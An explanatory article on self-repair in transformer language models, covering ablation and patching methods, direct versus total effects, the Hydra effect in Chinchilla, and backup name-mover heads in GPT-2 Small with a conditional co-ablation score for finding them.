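# Self-repair in language models: how later layers compensate for changes to earlier activations

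## The residual stream, interventions on it, and two ways to measure an effect

Self-repair is the tendency of a language model's later layers to offset part of a change that researchers make to its earlier activations, the vectors that each layer computes. Some researchers remove a part of the model to learn what it does from how the output changes. Others add a vector partway through the computation to change the model's behavior without retraining it. Both groups assume that the size of the change in the output reflects their intervention, and self-repair undermines that assumption.

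Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reported the first case. They studied GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter language model, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the answer to three components in the late layers, which they called name-mover heads, that attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. When they removed all three at once, the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

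To say how odd that 5% is, one has to know what the three heads were contributing beforehand, and what exactly "removed" means.

### How a transformer adds up its output

A transformer, the architecture behind virtually all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. For layer l:

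z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z is the stream, a is the output of the layer's attention part and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component writes something that cancels it.

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads (twelve in GPT-2 Small). A head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each earlier token, gathers content mainly from the streams of the tokens with the highest weights, and writes the mixture into the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so researchers can treat each head as a separate component. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix,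 applies a non-linear function to get a few thousand neuron activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix to produce a vector the same size as the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore subtract the average logit before comparing runs, or look at the gap between two logits. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between "Mary" and "John", which averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

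One step in this chain is not a sum. Before each layer reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model normalises it. The simpler of the two common recipes is RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write as follows for a stream with d entries:

RMSNorm(z) = G · z / σ(z), where σ(z) = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) / d)

G holds a learned gain for each entry. Normalisation divides the stream by σ(z), which is the stream's length over √d. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average entry first and adds a learned bias at the end. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in LayerNorm can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices except the division, because the divisor depends on the input. Because of this division, a component that changes the stream's length also rescales what every other component wrote.

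### Removing, swapping and adding

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

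*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the last two methods as deleting the information that varies across the reference set and keeping what is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. One name always occurs twice in their original sentences, so an average over those would have preserved the repetition. An advantage of resampling is that every replacement is a value the component actually produces. A single sample is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the effects over 15 alternative prompts. Even so, Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that combining a swapped output with an otherwise unchanged run may create a state that no input could produce.

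Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three kinds on one scale. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, and record the activation of a chosen unit on each. Let m be the midpoint of the two activations and Δ the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the original. Setting the unit to a value v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

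The dose is +1 for an untouched unit, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 at the partner's value. Suppose a unit has activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m is 3, Δ is −2, and zero ablation is a dose of −3. Setting this unit to zero pushes it well past the value that goes with "false", which is a much larger change than removing the difference between true and false. On another pair, zero would be a different dose, so two experiments that both report "ablating" a unit may have done quite different things to it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies a vision model, adds the output metric to the choices that affect the result and that researchers often leave unstated.

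Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the output of, say, one MLP with its saved Louvre value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The result doesn't show that the MLP carries information about English grammar, which is the same in both prompts.

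The direction of copying matters when a model has redundant components. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the answer. Copying a corrupted output into one head during a clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still works, and the experimenter may conclude that the first head has no role. Copying one head's clean output into a corrupted run restores the answer, which shows that the head can produce it. Path patching is a more precise variant that lets the change reach only chosen later components and holds the rest at their old values.

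Steering adds to the stream and leaves the components alone. *Steering Awareness* (2025) writes the operation as

H ← H + αv

where H is the residual stream at some layer, v is a fixed steering vector and α sets the strength. Most steering vectors are contrastive directions, meaning the difference between activations on text that shows some property and activations on text that lacks it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise, and added the vector at every token position after the prompt. In a common version of that recipe, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) follows, the two members of a pair are the same multiple-choice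 question with different answers attached, one that matches the target behaviour and one that does not.

Other experiments use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Each latent is one entry in that dictionary.

The residual stream is a sum, but adding a vector αv to it also changes the terms that later layers contribute, so the final stream does not equal the old one plus αv. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer reads the altered stream and, because normalisation and the MLPs are non-linear, writes a different output. Steering often works anyway, but according to the note this is an empirical finding that the architecture does not guarantee.

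### Direct effect and total effect

The sum does allow an exact account of a run in which nobody intervenes. Rushing and Nanda start from the final stream r at one position, written as the sum of the outputs of all components:

r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

The model normalises r and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. If the normalisation's divisor stays fixed at the value it had in this run, both steps are linear, and together they come to one matrix W and one constant vector b. The logits are then

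l = W(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) + b = WC₁ + WC₂ + … + WCₙ + b

The logit of the correct next token depends on only one row of W, written w. The direct effect of component i is w · Cᵢ, the amount its output adds directly to that logit. A head has a large direct effect when it writes strongly in the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Computing direct effects takes a single forward pass, but W must be recomputed for each input because the divisor changes.

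To measure the total effect, the experimenter replaces the component's output, lets everything after it recompute, and records the change in the logit. McGrath and colleagues define this alongside the change in direct effect, which is how much the logit would change if every other component and the divisor kept their original values. If the component's output changes from C to C′, the change in direct effect is w · (C′ − C). Under zero ablation, this equals the component's original direct effect with the sign reversed. Under resample ablation it is usually close to that, because an output from an unrelated text contributes almost nothing to this token's logit.

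In an invented model, one head A is followed by one MLP B, the divisor stays fixed, and b is zero. The correct token's logit is 3.0, and head A has a direct effect of 0.5.

| Run | Embedding | Head A | MLP B | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | – |
| A zeroed, B does not react | 0.4 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| A zeroed, B contributes more | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
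| A zeroed, B contributes less | 0.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

When B doesn't use what A wrote, the logit falls by exactly A's direct effect, and the two measures agree. Real models come close to this only near the output, where few components are left to react. The cleanest case comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-2 models until a constant could replace LayerNorm's divisor. With that replacement, only a fixed linear map follows the last MLP, so that MLP's direct and total effects must be equal.

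A drop of 0.9 is an unsurprising disagreement. It means that B had been using A's output, so A mattered by more than its own contribution to the logit. Some components matter only through their effect on later ones, so a small direct effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant. Wang and colleagues found heads that write almost nothing about "Mary" but keep the name-mover heads from attending to "John". A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect, because its output can reach the final position only through a later attention head.

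The drop of 0.2 is unexpected because the head's direct effect is 0.5. Rushing and Nanda use the same figures and count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. Something downstream must have contributed more to the correct token than before, or subtracted less from it. We can't tell from these figures which component it was, or whether its behavior should be called repair. A small total effect is not enough to show self-repair, since removing a component that never mattered also leaves the answer unchanged. To distinguish the two cases, we need the direct effect from the intact run.

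The size of a direct effect depends on how one treats the divisor. Rushing and Nanda freeze it when they compute a direct effect, so any change in it after an ablation counts as a downstream reaction, even though the change is not a response by a head or MLP. Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the logits when one subtracts a component's output from the final stream and normalises again, which makes the frozen version only an estimate. On 1,000 sequences of text, the estimate for GPT-2 Small's heads was off by an average of 49% of the typical size of the effect. The error vanished once they had removed LayerNorm. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses frozen direct effects to rank heads but does not assume that they sum to the effect of an intervention.

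In most layers of the model they tested, McGrath and colleagues found that total effects were smaller than direct ones. They had expected total effects to be at least as large, because removing a layer should take away its own contribution and also damage whatever relied on it. The name-mover heads fit this pattern too. They wrote strongly in the direction of "Mary", but when Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages, other components made up nearly all of the loss.

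## Self-repair after ablation and the Hydra effect

The shortfall between what a component contributes and what its removal costs has a standard measure. Rushing and Nanda define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

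### What the formula counts

For the same head, other outcomes would give these values:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Name |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | Downstream breakage |

Overcorrection means the model does better on this token without the head than with it. Downstream breakage means later components relied on the head and now do worse. Rushing and Nanda don't count breakage as self-repair and leave it aside, but the formula gives only the net result. If breakage lowers the logit by 0.4 and another component raises it by 0.3, the result is −0.1, which looks like mild breakage and no repair.

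The signs flip for a head that lowers the correct logit. Removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, later components have pushed it back down by 0.3, so self-repair is −0.3.

Redundancy alone does not count as self-repair under this formula. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to the correct token's logit, which is 2 above the next highest. Ablating one head lowers the logit by the full 0.5, and the model still gives the right answer. Self-repair is zero because nothing downstream has changed. It can be positive only if something after the ablated component behaves differently than in the intact run.

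A positive value still doesn't show that another component took over the ablated component's role. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is y = x + f, where x is a component that normally copies the input u. In one version, f always equals −x, so the output is always zero. In the other, f is zero when x equals u and becomes u when it doesn't, so the output is always u. Setting x to zero doesn't change the output in either version, so the formula gives full self-repair for both. But f replaces x only in the second version, since in the first it was just cancelling x.

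### Ablating whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues looked for such reactions in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts were 1,209 unfinished statements of fact from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

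For each prompt, they recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP. Then they resample-ablated all the heads in one attention layer at once and recorded the direct effects of the later layers again. Comparing the two records shows which later layers' direct effects changed and by how much.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they now lowered it less. The researchers named the increase in the later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They admit that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows and the total still falls.

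They call these examples largely anecdotal, so they repeated the procedure for every layer on every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later attention layers and MLPs, then fitted a line relating that sum to the ablated layer's original direct effect. A slope of one would mean full restoration, but the slope was below one at every layer past the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where the reaction was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

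The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the reaction was, not how large. The 70% includes both growth in later attention layers and weaker suppression by later MLPs. Attention contributed more than the MLPs when the ablated layer was early. At layer 23 almost all of the reaction came from the MLPs, so the most predictable compensation in the experiment was mostly not a Hydra effect in the narrow sense.

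The finding that few attention layers react has weaker support because it comes from the example prompts. It also covers only direct effects. A layer could change what it supplies to other layers while its own contribution to the logit stayed the same, and McGrath and colleagues say that detecting this would require ablating several layers at once.

Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout or any method that skips layers, and it still showed self-repair. Dropout may still strengthen the effect.

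It is unclear why models self-repair, since no component ever goes missing in ordinary use and the capacity to cope with a loss seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can do without it, but they did not test this.

### Removing one head at a time

Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and statements of fact are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They used a million tokens for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and the Pythia models (which were trained on The Pile), and fewer for larger models such as Llama-7B. For each head, they measured the direct effect on every token and the change in the logit after a resample ablation.

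In a plot of the change in the logit against the direct effect, a head with no repair lies on the line y = −x, and a head with full repair lies on the horizontal axis. In Pythia-1B, many heads lay in between. Some were in the last layer, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so no component can respond to a change in a head's output. The final normalisation accounts for the repair there.

Most heads matter for only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects cases in which the head did very little. Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every model family they tried. Self-repair may be quite different on a typical token, where the head is less active.

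They call the repair imperfect because ablating these heads still lowered the correct logit by a small but noticeable amount. Researchers can therefore still use ablation to find the most important heads. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a head that matters ten times as much as the next would still stand out if later layers hid 70% of its effect. But if later layers make up for one borderline head and not for another, a researcher may keep the wrong one.

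Rushing and Nanda call self-repair noisy because the amount of repair follows no simple rule. It varies widely between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 20, showed repair on average, but the amount ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect. When repair exceeded the direct effect, the model did better without the head.

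For the other two heads, the direct effect did not clearly predict how ablation would change the logit. One, a second head in layer 20, often had a large direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda suggest that later layers may compensate almost completely for its ablation.

The scatter also makes it hard to state repair as a percentage. If a head's direct effect on some token is 0.01 and the logit rises by 0.05 after the ablation, self-repair is 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda got usable percentages only by keeping the tokens with large direct effects and capping each value between 0 and 100%, which removes every case of overcorrection and breakage. They warn that both steps change the result a good deal.

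Some of the noise may come from resample ablation itself. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the replacement value depends on which other text the experimenter draws. If the texts come from two balanced classes, such as true and false statements, a draw from the same class leaves the unit almost unchanged and a draw from the opposite class reverses its signal. In their data, the strength of the ablation had a variance between 1.35 and 2.48 across draws, on a scale where +1 means the signal is untouched and −1 means it is fully reversed. They argue that this variation would make later components look erratic even if they responded in a perfectly regular way. This could explain why repeated ablations of one head on one token give different results, but Ahmad and colleagues did not show that it explains the scatter in Pythia-410M.

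### Holding the later heads still

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the sentences about Mary and John again in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* to measure where the repair comes from. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name, added up the lost direct effects, and compared the sum with the actual drop in the model's margin for that name. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the drop was 0.97 logits smaller than the sum. Of this difference, 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs, which on balance added more to the margin. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the right name's logit and now lowered it less. The remaining 0.14 or so came from normalisation.

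They then compared how six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, responded to damage that cost each one 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55 logits, so its average margin ended up slightly higher than before the damage. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired about 0.12, so about 0.38 of the loss reached the output.

The percentage recovered varies across these results. In a related test with a somewhat larger loss, Pythia-6.9B recovered about a third of it. McGrath and colleagues measured 70% in the Chinchilla model, which is about the same size. They ablated whole layers, used different replacement outputs, tested factual prompts and studied a different model family, and any of these differences could have affected the percentage.

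The same study directly tests whether the model keeps working because of redundancy or because other heads respond to the removal. After removing the retrieval heads, Gupta and colleagues fixed the outputs of the heads that had reacted, using their values from the intact run, and let everything after them recompute. If the other heads had already been contributing enough, this would make no difference.

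Holding the reacting heads fixed made a large difference. In Pythia-410M, the ablation removed 0.80 logits of direct effect, but the margin rose by 0.07 when every component was free to react. With the reacting heads fixed, including those that normally suppress the name, the margin fell by 0.73, nearly as much as the direct effect removed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, fixing them increased the drop from 0.58 to 1.02.

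The large model also shows that a net figure can be misleading. Its attention heads together seemed to make up only 0.07 logits, yet holding fixed only the heads that had compensated, and not the suppressing ones, caused a loss of about 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the response in larger models involves many heads whose changes partly cancel. They needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response in the 12-billion-parameter model, but only one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

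Self-repair also occurs when heads are degraded but not removed. Gupta and colleagues used deliberately crude rounding to convert the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. So compensation isn't limited to the artificial states that ablation creates, at least on this one task with its templated sentences.

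### Why surviving a deletion is weaker evidence

Language models also tolerate much cruder damage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted whole layers one at a time, attention and MLP together, and in a second experiment swapped two adjacent layers. The models still ranked the same token first in 72 to 95% of cases. Middle layers were the least sensitive, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

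The first layer was the exception in every model. Without it, the model spread its probability over many tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) similarly reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened the model's predictions.

These experiments don't establish large-scale self-repair. The top-ranked token is a coarse measure, because its logit can fall a long way before another token overtakes it. The experiments also don't measure the deleted layer's direct effect, so one can't tell whether later layers compensated for the deletion or the deleted layer never mattered. Lad and colleagues lean toward redundancy as the explanation. They think the residual stream lets many overlapping paths support the same output, so a model can lose one path without much harm. They mention self-repair as a further possibility.

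*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data, measures performance both immediately after a skipped layer and at the end of the model. In some cases performance dropped sharply and then recovered, which rules out that the layer never mattered. After damage to the early layers of one model, TabPFN(2.5), performance usually didn't recover. Even a recovery doesn't prove that the later layers were compensating, since they might have written the same thing had the layer not been skipped.

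If layers compensate for one another, removing several together should raise the prediction error by more than the sum of the single removals. *Accordion* (2026) found the reverse for neighboring layers in a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the error by amounts that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Removing all three at once raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. For layers further apart, such as 7, 11 and 15, the two figures were almost equal. One reading is that removing one layer from a closely linked run disrupts its neighbors, which would be breakage, although *Accordion* notes that the mismatch alone doesn't identify a mechanism.

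A network might also tolerate a deletion because the change is small compared with the rest of the stream. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* controls for this with random changes of the same size at the same position. In MambaVision, a vision model, compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the change.

### The weak baseline in early layers

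The self-repair formula depends on a measure of direct effect that becomes less reliable for layers further from the output. Researchers compute a layer's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, as if no other layers came in between. But early layers mostly produce intermediate results for later layers to use. When Lad and colleagues decoded the residual stream this way after each layer, the predictions stayed vague until about the middle of the model. By then, a simple classifier could already identify from the stream which sense of a word a sentence used, so the stream contained information that decoding with the unembedding matrix had missed.

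McGrath and colleagues ran into the same problem with early layers. Ablating them did great damage, although they had almost no direct effect. Suppose an early layer has a direct effect of 0.02 and removing it lowers the logit by 3. The formula gives −2.98, which looks like damage with no repair, even if the next layer halved a drop that would otherwise have been 6.

A compensating component can be missed for the same reason. If it restores something that later heads need, its own direct effect may not change. Ahmad and colleagues think this is why every compensator found so far is in a late layer. Rushing and Nanda likewise call the focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

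Measurements in the residual stream show that early layers react to one another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers write and found that, in five of the seven model families studied, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. This was clearest in the first two-thirds of the model. Interventions showed that the next layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues contrast this with self-repair because it happens in ordinary runs and on nearly every token. The finding shows reactions in a part of the model where a search based on logits would be least likely to find them, but it isn't evidence that early layers repair damage.

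Late layers may still do more of the repairing, since the model forms its prediction there, but the existing searches can't show how much more. Ahmad and colleagues measure a unit's contribution without relying on direct effects. However, they chose their candidate units by the words each one promotes or suppresses through the unembedding matrix, which also favors units near the output.

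## Backup heads

The best-documented compensating components are a few attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues found them while studying how the model completes sentences about Mary and John that end with "John gave a drink to". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object.

### How GPT-2 Small picks the name

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit (a set of connected components) of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. Some early heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the final position, where it leads the name movers to copy "Mary" rather than "John".

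The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head. On average they put 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector for each of many names, computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name, and checked which tokens that output would promote. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

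Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they help the model hedge, which would lower its training loss when its guess is wrong. Later researchers call the behavior of 10.7 copy suppression.

### The eight backup name movers

Most kinds of head in the circuit come in several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed any. The margin for "Mary" fell by 5%. They then measured every head's direct effect again with those heads removed. Heads that had contributed a little before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also lowered the right name's logit by less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, raised it.

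Wang and colleagues kept eight of the newly important heads and named them backup name movers, though the eight do not all behave alike. They chose heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the removal, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

| Heads | Behavior |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to the right name and copy it, much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
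| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favors that name |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and appears to write against it |

Only 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 replace the name movers in a plain sense. It is not obvious why 11.2 should help at all.

Backups also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads with every other head mean-ablated, the margin was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the backups or the negative name movers, differed from the full model by only 0.1, so the backups seem unnecessary if one looks only at the intact model's behavior.

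They therefore added another test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two respond alike. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two margins up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin. So even with eight backup heads, the circuit was missing components that matter when other heads are removed.

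### Removing name movers and backups together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same eleven heads in different combinations, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's margin on that template was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
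| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The name mover heads and the backup heads each limit the damage from losing the other. When the name movers alone are removed, the damage is only 0.28, and removing the backups alone does about the same. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. For random sets of heads of the same size, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum.

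About half the margin survives even the removal of all eleven heads, so something else must be contributing. The direct effects show how much:

| Heads | Direct effect, intact | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' total contribution nearly triples, a gain of 1.11 logits. But the other 133 heads gain 1.16, so the named backups account for only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The negative name movers are among those 133, and by Wang and colleagues' measurements they weaken after the removal. (Each column uses the normalisation divisor from its own run, so a little of both gains is rescaling.)

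The table also shows that the backups are not fully dormant. Together they already add 0.57 logits in the intact model.

### How a backup can go unseen

If a backup head did nothing until another head failed, standard measurements on the intact model might not distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove this using a small model that behaves like an OR gate.

Here is a version with numbers. P is a primary head, B is a backup and N is an irrelevant head. Each has the value 1 when it runs and 0 when we ablate it. The margin for the right name is

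margin = 2 × [P + (1 − P) × B]

N does not appear in the formula. The margin is 2 if P or B is running, and 0 if neither is.

| Heads ablated | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| N | 2 |
| P | 2 |
| P and N | 2 |
| P and B | 0 |

In the intact model, B and N both have the value 1. Ablating or slightly changing either one doesn't affect the output, because the formula multiplies B by 1 − P, which is zero. Any score that depends only on a head's activation, its gradient (the effect of a tiny change) and its single-ablation effect must therefore be the same for B and N. Once we remove P, ablating B lowers the output by 2, but ablating N still has no effect.

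This proves only that such a model is possible. The 0.57 logits above show that the backups in GPT-2 Small aren't quite like this. The proof also covers only facts about one head at a time, so a score that compares heads with one another might still succeed.

P and B are interchangeable in the formula, and ablating P alone does not hurt performance, so calling P the primary head and B the backup is arbitrary in the toy model. The labels are better justified in GPT-2 Small, where the name movers have much larger direct effects than the backup heads in the intact model.

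### The conditional co-ablation score

Gong and colleagues' remedy is to measure each head twice, with the primary heads in place and with them removed. The researcher has to supply the set of primary heads, S. For a candidate head u, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate u alone and record z(u). The effect of u in the intact model is δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate all of S, leave u running, and record z(S).
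4. Ablate S and u together and record z(S, u). The effect of u in the damaged model is δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S, u).
5. Convert both effects to sizes, written E, and subtract:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

Each δ contains the change in logit for every token in the vocabulary. E is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Because of this weighting, changes to very unlikely tokens barely affect E. An equal shift in every logit has zero variance, which is appropriate because it leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

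In the toy example, suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only tokens. A margin of 2 gives "Mary" a probability of 0.88. With P ablated, ablating B moves one logit by 2, and the variance is 2² × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.42. B had no effect in the intact model, so its score is 0.42. N scores 0. Even an important head would score 0 if it mattered equally with and without P, because the score is only the increase in a head's effect after P is ablated.

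With several primary heads, u might interact with each one separately, with particular pairs, or only with all of them at once. Three name movers give seven combinations. Gong and colleagues show that the change in u's effect, δ(u | S) − δ(u), is exactly the sum of all seven interactions, so there is no need to measure them one by one.

### How well the score finds the known backups

Excluding the three name movers leaves 141 heads to rank in GPT-2 Small, and eight of these are documented backups. Gong and colleagues report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

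| Score | Measured in | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head, no subtraction | Damaged model | 0.758 |
| Best gradient-based score, with subtraction | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal. The gradient-based score reached only 0.665 in the intact model, but it does almost as well as conditional co-ablation when it is measured both before and after the removal.

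The ranking has errors near the top despite an AUC of 0.941. Only four of the eight documented backups are among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six are in the top twenty.

It matters which heads are missing, not just how severe the damage is. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and how far they shifted the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Two further checks supported the result for the name movers. Ranking only the heads in layers 9 to 11, where all the documented backups are, still gave an AUC of 0.909. Holding the normalisation statistics at their intact values raised the AUC to about 0.98.

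A more serious worry is circularity. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and finding which heads then had large direct effects. The new score is also designed to find heads that matter more after that removal. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect, which is close to the original procedure, gives 0.971.

Gong and colleagues addressed this by making a second list using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the margin. They found five, of which three were documented backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 against this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Five heads is a small sample, but the agreement can't be a result of how Wang and colleagues chose their backup heads.

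The second list also shows that the intact model contains clues about which heads are backups. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name finds the documented backups with an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93. Neither result contradicts the proof, which doesn't cover this kind of information. But a researcher who already knows what a name mover looks like could find most of these backups without removing anything.

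### Whether the selected heads do the repairing

A head might become more important after other heads are removed even if its own output stays the same. To test whether changes in the heads' outputs matter, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the eight top-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing the documented backups instead lowered it by a further 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

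The documented backups also respond more strongly when more name movers are removed. The size of their outputs rose by 3% when the researchers removed one name mover, 8% when they removed two and 15% when they removed three, while the outputs of random heads stayed about the same size.

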